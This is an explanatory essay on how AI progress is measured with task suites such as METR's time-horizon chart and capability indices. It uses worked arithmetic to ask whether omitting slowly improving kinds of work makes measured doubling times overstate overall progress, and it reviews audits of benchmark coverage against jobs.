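# Do the task suites that track language models leave out the capabilities that improve slowly?

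## How a set of tasks becomes a claim about the speed of progress

Language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions, write software and can now carry out long stretches of computer work on their own. New ones appear every few months, and investors, governments and others who have to plan around them want to know how fast they are improving. The usual way to find out is to run each new model on a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks with grading rules. A benchmark is a published task suite with a standard score.

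Most suites hold tasks that cost little to run and that a program can grade, so many of the tasks involve software, mathematics or question answering. Much of the work people do is very different. If models improve more slowly at the work the suites leave out, then measured progress is faster than overall progress, and no one could tell from the scores. To judge how likely this error is and how large it could be, it helps to know first how researchers get a rate of progress from a set of tasks.

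### From tasks to a trend

A single benchmark is a poor measure of the speed of progress. Models soon saturate it, meaning that the best of them score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers replace it with a harder one on a different scale. Scores from successive benchmarks therefore do not form a single trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains this problem for general readers.

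METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed measuring tasks on a common scale, the time they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses this scale to plot models from 2019 and 2025 on the same chart, which has since become the most widely quoted picture of AI progress.

The team chose 170 tasks, mostly from programming and machine-learning research. One of the shortest takes about three seconds and is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another takes just under an hour and is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using only example files to work out the rules. One of the longest takes eight hours and is to rewrite a trading simulator so that it runs thirty times faster.

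Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, then made more than 800 timed attempts, covering most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (an average on the logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt). The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks. The professionals were new to the projects they worked on, which affects how to read every number that follows. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

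The team then ran each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic grader scored the results. Where a task allowed partial scores, the team counted any score that reached a human-performance threshold as a success. By the end of this stage, the team had a length in human time for every task and a list of each model's successes and failures.

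### The time horizon

The time horizon turns that list into one number. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's results:

p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are fitted for each model. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When a task is as long as h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

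An invented example makes it easier to see. Suppose two models, released a year apart, have these success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model A | Model B, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 89% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 33% |

Model A succeeds on two in three one-hour tasks and one in three four-hour tasks. Its curve crosses 50% at two hours, which is midway between them on the logarithmic scale, one doubling from each. (With natural logarithms, β is 1 here and the odds of success are h divided by t.) At 80% success, its time horizon is 30 minutes. Model B's results are Model A's moved down a row, so its 50% horizon is eight hours. The horizon doubled twice in twelve months, from two hours to eight, so the doubling time, the calendar time it takes the horizon to double, is six months. With many models,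 the researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and calculate the doubling time from its slope.

The table also shows how a suite can become too easy to measure a model's horizon. A Model C with a horizon of 32 hours would pass two-thirds of its attempts on even the longest tasks, so the suite would have no tasks long enough to measure its 50% point.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its chart, corrects two common misreadings. The first is that a two-hour horizon means the model works for two hours, when it is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. The second is that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near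 that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The current figures

Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Along the trend line through the models from that period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They already suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024.

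Later estimates of the recent doubling time are much shorter. METR (2026), announcing an enlarged suite in January, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gave around 3.5 months in May. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a November summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months but attributes that figure to the original plot, apparently by mistake. Together, these estimates put the doubling time since 2024 at about three to four months, compared with seven months over the longer record.

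The horizons have become harder to estimate precisely, for the reason the invented Model C illustrates. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that they rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee also notes that METR's confidence interval for the last of these runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Since May, METR has warned on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

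The other common yardstick is a capability index, which gives each model one score, fitted statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and some developers keep versions of their own. The best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's index and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Points mean little by themselves, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and every 3.7 months. These results match METR's trend partly because the rule comes from models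 that METR had measured. Even an independent match would not be reassuring if METR's tasks and the index's benchmarks left out the same sorts of tasks.

METR spent eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this. Infobae also reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

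### The ladder of claims

Few people stop at the doubling time. The claims they build on it form a ladder, and each rung takes in tasks that the rung below did not:

1. Progress on this suite: the time horizon on METR's tasks doubles every so many months.
2. Progress in software: models are improving at that speed in software engineering as professionals practise it.
3. Models "getting smarter": the improvement is general, and the suite is a sample of it.
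4. AI able to do most work: if the line continues, models will soon do most of what people are paid for.

Kwa and colleagues state their main result for the task suite and extend it to software only conditionally. If the trend continues and applies to real software work, they expect a model with a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2029. Others generalize more readily. In *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), Coast FM cites METR for the claim that AI as a whole gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez restates the Anthropic finding as two years of progress in one, though she notes that it holds for tasks we can easily measure.

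Second Thoughts complains that many readers took the 2025 study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, finds the same suggestion in the posts that spread the chart, and argues that the benchmark offers almost no evidence for that prediction, partly because its tasks are so unlike real ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites that forecast alongside findings that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

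The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes developers competing over their time-horizon scores and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs of a slowdown. The scores also influence specialists' forecasts. In January, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how her view changed. By early March, she had concluded from the 12-hour reading for Opus 4.6 that her software forecasts were much too conservative, even though she works at METR and did not take the number literally.

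Missing tasks begin to matter when a claim extends beyond the suite itself. A claim about the suite covers only the tasks in it, though it has to mean exactly this suite, since METR noted in January that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. A claim about software can be wrong if the suite leaves out software work that is hard to grade automatically. For a claim about general ability, the suite may lack whole domains, which are groups of tasks that call on similar knowledge and skills. Coverage, meaning how much of the work or ability in question the suite represents, shrinks with each broader claim because the tasks stay the same.

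The claim about most work also needs a weight for each kind of task and evidence of reliability, and no trend line supplies either. A domain that fills half of working life should count for more than one that fills an hour a month. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar, and few employers would hand over a job at that rate.

### Level and rate

Whether omitting a domain distorts the measured speed of progress depends on how fast models are improving in it (the rate), not on how well they do in it at one date (the level). Much of the public argument conflates the two, but models that do poorly in a domain may still be improving quickly.

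If the time horizon is 8 hours in software and 30 minutes in some neglected domain, the two differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the neglected domain reaches any given level sixteen months after software does, and this lag stays constant. A suite that omits the domain would then overstate the overall level but measure the rate of progress correctly. If the neglected domain's horizon instead doubles once a year while software's still doubles every four months, the neglected domain needs four years to reach software's current level, and the factor of 16 grows to 64 within twelve months. In that case, a doubling time measured on software alone would badly misdescribe the progress of models in general.

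METR's own data show that the length of the horizons can change a lot while their doubling time barely changes. When Kwa and colleagues required 80% success instead of 50%, horizons fell to between a quarter and a sixth of their length, but the doubling time only went from 207 days to 204. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length changes the slope, and ErnestScribbler points out one that the public data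 cannot rule out, which is that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks.

Reports that models are weak at something usually describe their current level of ability, not how fast they are improving. A Newsroom America headline says AI gains lag on judgment, and the article's evidence is that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. This shows a low level of performance in November 2026. Measuring the rate of improvement would require repeating the exercise with earlier or later models.

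Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at 80% success in the company's own research. He also argues that the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a lag of fifteen to twenty months at the recent pace, but the lag will not stay fixed if the growth rates also differ.

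## How leaving tasks out can distort a measured rate: the theory

Calling progress in a domain slow may mean any of four things. Models may perform worse there than in other domains. They may have started improving later, after years in which performance barely changed. They may be improving at a lower rate. Or they may face a lower ceiling, so that improvement stops in this domain while it continues in others.

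On a chart of the logarithm of the time horizon against date, a capability at a lower level appears as a line below the others with the same slope, and one that improves at a smaller rate appears as a line with a gentler slope. A capability that starts improving later appears flat until it starts, and then looks the same as one at a lower level. For example, if horizons double every four months, starting twenty months late produces the same line as being five doublings lower.

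An optimistic explanation for little progress in a domain so far is that progress there will start later than elsewhere. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein grants that developers concentrate on software, so results there may overstate what models can do in other domains. But he argues that if the training methods are general, extending them to other work may be relatively easy and largely a matter of commercialisation. Progress in those domains would then start late but proceed at roughly the usual rate. If the methods do not carry over, the rate stays low. We cannot distinguish these two cases from measurements taken before progress begins.

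Ceilings are just as hard to see in advance. The analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results about equally well, but the curves give very different predictions. If the data cannot separate those curves in software, where the record is best, data in any field are unlikely to reveal a ceiling before models come close to it. A test can also impose its own ceiling. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives the example of a suite with enough broken tasks that no model can score above 98%. Every model's 99% time horizon would then be zero, however good the model was.

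### Why percentage points mislead

Comparing rates of improvement across domains requires a common unit, and percentage points are a poor one. Suppose a model's successor raises the score from 10% to 50% in one domain and from 90% to 99% in another. The gains are 40 and 9 percentage points, but the odds of success, p / (1 − p), rise ninefold in the first domain (from 1/9 to 1) and elevenfold in the second (from 9 to 99). Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, so that equal multiplications become equal steps. On that scale the first domain gains 2.2 units and the second gains 2.4, so the second improved slightly more.

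If a model's log-odds of success rise steadily, its score climbs slowly near 0%, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. A domain can therefore appear to improve slowly or quickly just because of where its scores fall in that range.

Log-odds help only partly, because one unit can represent different amounts of improvement on different suites. In METR's formula, that amount depends on the steepness β, which measures how sharply success depends on task length. When β is 1, a gain of 2.2 units means that the horizon grew ninefold, or by 3.2 doublings. When β is 0.5, the same gain means 81-fold growth, or 6.3 doublings. The same improvement therefore raises the score more on a suite with a higher β.

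Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. A typical benchmark combines results from a mix of tasks, so how much progress a point represents depends on which tasks its makers chose and how they add up the results. Such scores can still be used to rank models roughly or to tell whether a model has reached some milestone, but not to tell whether progress has slowed or jumped. Lizka gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them, it may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that those 60 similar problems all need.

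Lizka makes an exception for measures in real quantities, and names METR's time horizon as one. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* does not allow this exception. It requires an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Hours of human time are far from an interval scale of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in computing that led up to Opus 4.5.

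The essay suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions commonly fit that pattern, and a less able person tends to need a constant multiple of a more able person's time. If this holds for METR's tasks, models that improve at a steady pace will have time horizons that grow exponentially. On METR's suite, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points in overall score, so the same results can look like slow growth in score or explosive growth in horizon.

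Counting doublings removes the absurdity about Opus, since going from 293 to 719 minutes is only 1.3 doublings. But a doubling may still represent different gains in ability in different domains. If making a task one notch harder doubles the time it takes a programmer and quadruples the time it takes a lawyer, models that gain one notch a year in both fields would have a doubling time of twelve months in software and six in law. Their progress in ability would be equal, but human time is the right unit for claims about how soon models can take over week-long pieces of work, and by that measure law would be moving faster.

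### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject human time as a measure of difficulty. The time people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time they take to answer a question depends on its wording, the reasoning it needs, and their knowledge and tools. METR's chart showed GPT-4 succeeding half the time on tasks that take people four minutes. Marcus and Davis think one could probably assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 would score 50%, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes. They see no sensible figure for songwriting, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

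METR's case for the measure is mainly that it works on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared their models' average success rate with the logarithm of human time and got an R² of about 0.8, meaning that task length accounted for about four-fifths of the variation. This relationship was not guaranteed, and it need not hold on other tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs with known prices. Those prices should track the hours an engineer would need, yet OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. METR admits that it does not know why.

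Rein also explains why METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people rather than by how few people can do it. Models can solve Olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, yet they fumble errands that most people find easy. METR wanted a measure that sets expertise aside and comes closer to counting the actions a task requires. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries that this measure gives similar scores to tasks of different difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a certain class of differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, although the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein accepts the example. He told AXRP that METR has not tried every alternative, and that ratings of how messy a task is predict some failures that its length does not.

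None of this makes the four-minute figure for GPT-4 reliable. Kwa and colleagues themselves warn that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones will lengthen every model's horizon. For that reason, they trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon. The two task collections that Marcus and Davis imagine give horizons that differ by a factor of 40. Both collections would give the same rate if that factor stayed constant for later models, but different rates if it grew or shrank from model to model. Likewise, leaving out a domain would change the measured rate only if the factor separating its horizons from those of the measured domains changed from model to model.

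### A gap that stays the same

Leaving out a domain can make a suite overstate the time horizon without overstating how fast it grows. Suppose the time horizon in the missing domain is 50 times shorter than on the included tasks, but both double every four months. A factor of 50 is about 5.64 doublings (log₂ 50), so the missing domain trails by about 23 months.

Gaps of this size exist. After publishing *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks. If both were doubling every four months, computer use would lag software by 21 to 27 months.

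Adding the missing domain to the suite would shorten the horizons without changing their growth. When the horizon doubles in both domains, the combined success rate on two-hour tasks becomes what it used to be on one-hour tasks, and so on along the whole scale. The combined horizon therefore doubles as well, whatever share of the tasks each domain supplies. (The lag in months does depend on the common pace. At a doubling every seven months, a factor of 50 amounts to nearly 40 months.)

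This reasoning assumes that the mix of tasks is the same at every length, which is not true of METR's suite. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so the types that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the results there. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning problems on which that model did very well. At a four-month doubling time, that difference equals about three months of progress. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5 to 10%.

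An uneven mix of tasks can also change the shape of the trend. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while its longer ones require many steps in a row, so small gains in reliability per step compound. If a model's reliability rises from 95% to 97% per step, its success rate rises by two points on a one-step task, but from 36% to 54% on a twenty-step task. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses this mechanism to question the acceleration of 2024. Around that time, models had largely mastered the short tasks and were moving on to the long ones, so steady improvement could have looked like acceleration.

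An experiment by METR shows that results on short tasks can affect the estimate of a model's horizon on long ones. When every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes was changed to a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper once it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. The essay's explanation is consistent with this odd result. It is also consistent with the finding by Kwa and colleagues that growth from 2023 to 2025, measured without the single-step tasks, was about 20% faster than over the whole period, although a real acceleration would also explain that finding.

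### When the speeds differ

Now let the missing domains improve more slowly. Take a suite that represents 60% of the work people do, where horizons double three times a year, and let the other 40% manage 0.6 doublings a year. The average over all the work is

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.04 doublings a year,

which is a doubling time of 5.9 months. The suite shows four months. In general, if the suite covers a share w of the work and the rates inside and outside it are r₁ and r₂, it overstates the average rate by (1 − w)(r₁ − r₂). So a large omission does no harm when the rates are equal, and a very slow domain does little harm when it is a small part of the total. If the omitted work is improving faster than the rest, the result is negative and the suite understates progress.

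The table gives the true average doubling time for a suite that shows four months.

| Share of work left out | Omitted work doubles every 20 months | Every 8 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 months | 4.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 40% | 5.9 months | 5.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 70% | 9.1 months | 6.2 months | 2.4 months |

The doubling time would rise from four months to about a year only if the omitted work made up most of all work and models improved at it very slowly. Someone who believes that most paid work looks nothing like METR's tasks may believe both.

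These figures average the number of doublings, but other averages are possible. If both parts of the work start at a horizon of one hour, after two years the fast part reaches 64 hours and the slow part 2.3 hours. Averaging the doublings gives a typical horizon of about 17 hours. The ordinary weighted average of the hours is 39, because the fast part dominates it, and this average has a doubling time of 4.5 months over the two years. Over longer periods, its doubling time gets closer to the fast part's four months, and the slow part affects it less.

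A third possibility is that a piece of work counts as done only when every part of it is done. In that case, the shorter horizon determines the result, and the doubling time is 20 months. Epoch AI gives email as an example. Models can write a plausible message faster than anyone, but replying to a job offer also requires knowing the recipient's schedule and whether they want the job, and following up on a project requires knowing what people said about it in person. Without that information, a model could not take over someone's email, however well it wrote.

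Computer engineers know a milder version of the argument as Amdahl's law. If models did the fast 60% of a job instantly and people did the remaining 40% at their old speed, the job would take 40% as long as before. It would be done 2.5 times as fast, and further progress on the fast part could not speed it up any more.

However, the slow part does not always set the pace from the start. If its horizon begins at 32 hours and the fast part's at one hour, the fast part limits the work for the first 25 months, and a suite made up only of fast tasks measures the pace correctly. The slow part then becomes the limit, and the overall horizon doubles every 20 months instead of every four. A suite without the slow part would not show this change.

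The slowest-part argument is strongest against predictions that models will replace people in whole jobs. It is weaker evidence about how useful models are, because people can keep the parts that models do badly and hand over the rest. Epoch AI notes that automation has historically required firms to reorganise their work.

### Tasks chosen because models will soon solve them

The discussion so far has assumed that tasks are left out for no particular reason. In practice, benchmark developers choose tasks partly for reasons connected to the speed of progress. METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one to two years, and acknowledges that this may introduce selection bias.

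Imagine that work consists of four equally important domains. Each needs a certain number of doublings before models can do its tasks.

| Domain | Doublings needed | Doublings a year | Models get there in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and fast | 1 | 3 | 4 months |
| Near and slow | 1 | 0.6 | 20 months |
| Far and fast | 6 | 3 | 2 years |
| Far and slow | 6 | 0.6 | 10 years |

The average rate across all four domains is 1.8 doublings a year, or one every 6.7 months. A developer who keeps only what models should manage within two years leaves out the domain where models are far from success and improving slowly. The average of the remaining three is 2.2 doublings a year, or one every 5.5 months. This can happen even if no one is trying to flatter the models, because a domain where models are far from success can meet the two-year deadline only if they improve quickly.

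The size of the bias depends on the deadline in a complicated way. With a one-year deadline, only the near and fast domain is included, and the measured rate is 3. With a 21-month deadline, both near domains are included, and their average happens to be 1.8, the correct figure. A ten-year deadline includes every domain.

The effect changes again if distance and speed are correlated. Without the near, slow domain and the far, fast one, all distant work is slow. A two-year limit then gives a measured rate of 3, while the true average is still 1.8. With the opposite pairing, in which near work is slow and far work is fast, the same limit excludes nothing. The developers' rule therefore biases the rate only through the relation between how far models have to go and how fast they are improving, and that relation is unknown for work that no suite includes.

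### Biases that hide progress

Developers also discard tasks for being too easy. Kwa and colleagues observe that benchmarks often consist of tasks chosen because current models do worse on them than people do. They cite HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, whose developers removed questions that the best models of the time could answer. This filtering makes models look worse than they are when the benchmark is published.

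Leaving out the tasks that a model already solves tends to make models look as if they improve faster than they do. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the developer throws out the 50 that it solves on its first attempt. Its score on the rest is zero, which understates its ability. On a second attempt, the same model solves about 25 of them, so its score jumps to 50% without any progress. Real models are more consistent than this, which makes the effect smaller, but any failure that was partly due to chance is still likely to disappear when the next model tries the task.

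Saturation makes models' progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 97% to 99% has roughly tripled its odds of success, but its score has risen by only two points. If a few of the tasks are faulty, the score may not rise at all. An average over many benchmarks that keeps the old ones in will show progress slowing as more of them saturate, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

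The direction of the distortion is less clear for time horizons, since METR suspects that its recent estimates are too high. One reason is that the human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose length someone overestimated, and the best models are the ones whose horizons depend on those tasks. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A 30% cut is half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the recent pace.

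The comparison with people can also hide progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should not be held to the same success rate at every task length, because people do not meet it. According to Epoch AI, METR's professionals succeeded at nearly all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. If people's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, a model that reaches 50% on longer and longer tasks is catching up with people faster than its time horizon suggests. METR also calculates task lengths from successful attempts alone. Counting a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours would increase the estimated task lengths, and therefore the horizons. If failures are more common on long tasks, it would also make horizons grow faster. But as Epoch AI and Rein point out, people often failed because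 they got bored, lacked particular expertise or could earn more by moving on to another task, so the raw failure rates exaggerate this bias.

Task suites also leave out things that machines already do extremely well. Epoch AI cites a calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, and that modern ones would have horizons of decades. The calculation depends on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, and chess programs are not language models. Finding information in very long texts is a fairer example. By 2025, language models could do this quickly with texts that most people would need days to read. Few developers would build a new suite around such an ability, because the scores would barely differ between models.

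Dropping what models have mastered removes fast domains first, since models finish those soonest. In the example of four imaginary domains, models have mastered the near and fast domain after one year, so a developer starting a new suite leaves it out. The developer also leaves out the far and slow domain because it is still nine years from success. The remaining two average 1.8 doublings a year, which is the true average, so the biases cancel exactly. After eight years, only the far and slow domain is left, now two years from success. Progress measured on a suite built from it would be 0.6 doublings a year, a third of the true average, even though no domain has changed speed. In practice, people keep finding new kinds of work to test, and whether models improve at those quickly or slowly is again an open question.

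A suite can leave out both slow-improving and fast-improving work. Suppose it covers half of all work and shows three doublings a year. Another 40% of work is slow, at 0.6 doublings a year, and the remaining 10% is work that models already do so well that nobody tests it, where they improve at six doublings a year. (Six is fast, but Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, or about five doublings a year, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They think flawed time estimates made that doubling time too short.) The true average is 2.34 doublings a year, so the suite overstates progress. If the shares are instead 20% slow and 30% fast, the average is 3.42 and the same suite understates progress. This arithmetic gives the size of the error for any given shares and rates, but whether a real suite overstates or understates progress depends on how fast models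 improve at the work it leaves out.

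## What the suites contain and why some work is missing

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks by kind of work and compared the result with the labour market, which is one way to find out what the suites leave out. Agent benchmarks test whether a model can complete a task with several steps in a browser, on a desktop or in some other interactive environment.

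### Agent benchmarks and American jobs

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Because many are near-copies, the team sampled the larger benchmarks in small batches until further batches added almost no new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks.

It classified them using two lists from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations. One list groups jobs into 23 families, such as legal work or management, and the other has 41 work activities, such as getting information. The language model GPT-5 assigned each task to every job and activity the task seemed to involve, and human annotators agreed with it about nine times in ten. Most disagreements were over vague tasks. For instance, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming.

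Computer and mathematical jobs dominate the result. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a news summary of the audit, they account for 8,622 examples and employ 5.2 million people. Office and administrative support accounts for 3,186 examples and employs 18.2 million, so computing has more than nine times as many examples per worker. (The paper puts computer and mathematical jobs at 7.6% of employment. That would imply a workforce of only 68 million, so the figure may count digital work alone.)

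Physical labour does not explain the largest gaps. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work, 70% of legal work and 71% of architecture and engineering work is digital, yet these fields account for 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the benchmark examples respectively. Managers' combined earnings are also more than twice those of computer and mathematical workers.

The tasks are spread just as unevenly across work activities. A disproportionate share involve two of the 41 activities, getting information and working with computers, which make up only about 5.5% of employment when activities are weighted by their importance to each job. Very few tasks involve dealing with other people, though it is part of most jobs. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), which maps public benchmarks onto the same 41 activities for use in banking, found the same gap in interpersonal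 and physical work.

Wang and colleagues also report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the jobs list and 85.4% of the activities, which appears to mean 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. These percentages overstate the coverage, because a single task is enough to count a category as covered. Outside computing, business and office work, few of the tasks involve more than six steps.

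The audit itself leaves out single-step tests, which exist for many of the neglected fields. It also includes only two benchmarks of physical work, because most robotics benchmarks test simple movements or set their goals with pictures, and neither kind fits a list of occupations. The team asks readers to treat its findings about physical work with caution.

### What developers choose to report

Wang and colleagues took up to about 300 tasks from most benchmarks, regardless of how many developers use them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, looked instead at the results that developers publicize. They found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

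Ten of the 15 most popular suites include mathematics and three test programming. The other two test factual recall and the ability to follow instructions. Some tests of general knowledge also lean towards science. Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics and 9% humanities and social science, and GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology.

The tilt is milder across the five general-knowledge benchmarks that the team studied closely. Science and mathematics make up 30% of their questions, humanities and social science 19%, and law 7%. But these are exam questions, so a model can answer questions about contract law without having to negotiate a contract.

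The bigger problem for measuring a rate is that developers rarely repeat a test. About 63% of the benchmarks were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A benchmark that appears once measures performance at one point, so it can't show how quickly performance improves. The newer fields also have the shortest records. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning, for example, date from 2025. During that year, developers moved towards multi-step tasks and mentioned mathematics and coding less often.

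In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised the habit of treating a few benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI, according to a summary by Baack and colleagues. Some researchers still do this. The MMLU-Pro team, for example, presents its set of multiple-choice exam questions as a measure of progress towards AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

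### METR's suite in detail

METR claims less for its tasks, which Kwa and colleagues chose to capture skills needed for research or software engineering. According to Witkin, 66 of the original 170 tasks are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. The other 97 come from HCAST, METR's own collection, whose tasks take from about a minute to 30 hours. HCAST is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with a few simpler jobs such as looking up facts on Wikipedia.

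These 97 tasks have to cover almost the whole range in which recent models have improved, and parts of that range contain very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of 2025, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Just six of these took more than two hours, and most of the six were cybersecurity contests, in which the player has to break into a system.

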